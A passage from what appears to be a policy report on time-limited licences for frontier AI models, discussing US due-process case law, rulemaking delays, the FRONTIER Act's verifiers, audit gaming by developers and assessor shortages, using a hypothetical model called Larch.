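- **Timing:** Changes often come in clusters, as they did after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. For the same number of changes a year, clustering leaves findings current for longer. Some changes, such as criminals' growing interest in Larch, have no clear date at all.
- **Quality:** Reviews miss things, and some findings were wrong on the day of release. Both make the true figures worse.
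- **Severity:** The formula treats a minor new feature and a broken safeguard alike, and even counts changes that make the model safer.

The rate may also fall as a product ages. That would favour review intervals that grow longer over time, like those proposed for medical AI, as long as the next review comes before the model is retired.

### Refusing to renew an approval under American law

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that licences that lapse unless renewed on time would spare US regulators a procedural burden. The US government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property, and a licence without an end date could give the developer an indefinite entitlement. To end it, the regulator might first have to give the developer notice and a hearing.

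They rely on *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). A state university in Wisconsin had hired David Roth for one year and decided not to rehire him, without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing, because his contract entitled him to only one year's work and his hope of being rehired did not give him a claim to another.

In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), by contrast, Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they posted security for the possible damages. The Court held that the state had to give a driver a hearing on whether he might be at fault before suspending his licence. A regulator that cancelled Larch's approval in June, halfway through its term, would be in Georgia's position, but it would be in the university's position if the approval ran out in January and the developer had not applied for another.

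The comparison with Roth is weaker if the developer applies for renewal. Roth's contract promised nothing about renewal, but a law on AI models would probably list what a developer must show, and a developer that had shown it could claim to be entitled to the new approval. In *Perry v. Sindermann*, decided the same day as Roth's case, the Court held that a Texas college teacher on successive one-year contracts should have the chance to prove that the college's practices had given him a form of tenure. Larch's developer might make a similar argument if a regulator had routinely renewed the model's approval four times.

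Congress could reduce the uncertainty by stating in the law that each approval ends on its expiry date and creates no right to renewal. It would also have to decide whether the old approval stays in force while the regulator considers a renewal application filed on time, as Indian Point 2's licence did. An expiry date spares the regulator a hearing mainly when the developer applies late or not at all. In other cases, its main legal benefit is that it shifts the burden of proof.

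The government can act more easily in an emergency. Courts have let it seize diseased food without a prior hearing, and Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the same for a model that poses an imminent danger. They warn that the developer might still claim compensation for its investment.

The regulator also needs to be able to update the tests that developers must pass at renewal. Under ordinary American procedure, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant draft rule. Public comment then takes 30 to 60 days, or longer for a complex rule, and a final review can take another 90. At the upper end, that is about eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. The steps for a separate approval to collect information from companies add up to 268 days. A regulator that changed its tests this way could not keep up with a six-month cycle.

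Mark and Scher want Congress to grant exemptions from these procedures. The *FRONTIER Act* suggests instead that verifiers choose their own test methods and be required to explain how they will keep them current. New tests would then not need new federal rules, but the government would have less control over the tests' quality.

### Box-ticking, scarce assessors and large firms

Critics of safety cases have long complained that companies write them to satisfy a rule and then ignore them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites a 2008 criticism of "safety case shelf-ware". A fixed review date could encourage this habit, as the recycled data in some of New York's hiring audits suggests. A fixed date also gives a company time to prepare for the test. Salvador recalls that Volkswagen installed devices in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving.

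Proposals usually try to make reviews harder to predict. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods, widen an audit when they find something unexpected, and keep their test questions secret from the company. Salvador suggests that the regulator repeat a sample of the developer's experiments without announcing which ones. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, a verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected and it had not warned of the problem. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the risk of losing their licence would have to be their main incentive to be careful.

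Assessors are also in short supply, as they were when Europe's medical device certificates were due to expire. Many experts own shares in the companies they would have to audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares but let recent employees do narrow technical work if they disclose their interests. Reviewing a company's governance once for all its models would also save time, but models that differ would still need their own tests.

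The *FRONTIER Act* addresses the European problem by starting the duty to hire a verifier one year after the government first licenses one with room for a client, instead of on a fixed date. But a single small verifier could start that one-year period for every large developer. It would be safer to excuse a developer that can show it asked every licensed verifier and found none available. The bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on verifiers' capacity, which would at least reveal a shortage early.

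Smith warns that complex licensing rules could entrench a few powerful companies. The cost of repeated reviews is a minor part of this problem for developers of the most capable models. A company that just meets the bill's threshold of $1 billion over three years spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, and a more thorough audit, at around $1 million, would add about 0.3 per cent to that. Salvador likewise considers the burden on small firms one of the easier problems to solve.

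The objection is stronger for small companies that build products on other developers' models. A start-up selling software to a few police forces could struggle to pay for a yearly reassessment. A regulator could let the start-up rely on the model developer's latest review and assess only what the start-up has added.

Exempting small developers creates a different risk because, as training methods improve, a company may be able to build a dangerous model with less money and computing power than the law's threshold. Salvador ranks this among the hardest problems for approval schemes. The *FRONTIER Act* would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover such a company.

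### Danger before the due date

A review date can also give a developer an excuse to wait. If researchers break Larch's safeguards in March, its developer may prefer to wait until the July review, when it has to write a report anyway. Even if the developer acts in good faith, staff preparing for a scheduled review may have less time for an unexpected problem.

Every detailed proposal with a fixed review interval also calls for reviews when certain events occur, and a law could state that waiting for the next scheduled review is never a valid reason for delay. The *FRONTIER Act* goes further by letting the government demand an extra assessment at any time. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can act before holding a hearing.

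These deadlines have the same gap as the EU Code's deadlines for incident reports, because they start only when the verifier reaches its conclusion. A verifier could read about the March attack and take until July to decide whether it affects Larch. The bill could close the gap by also setting a deadline for that decision, such as 14 days after someone publishes a serious attack on the same or a similar model.
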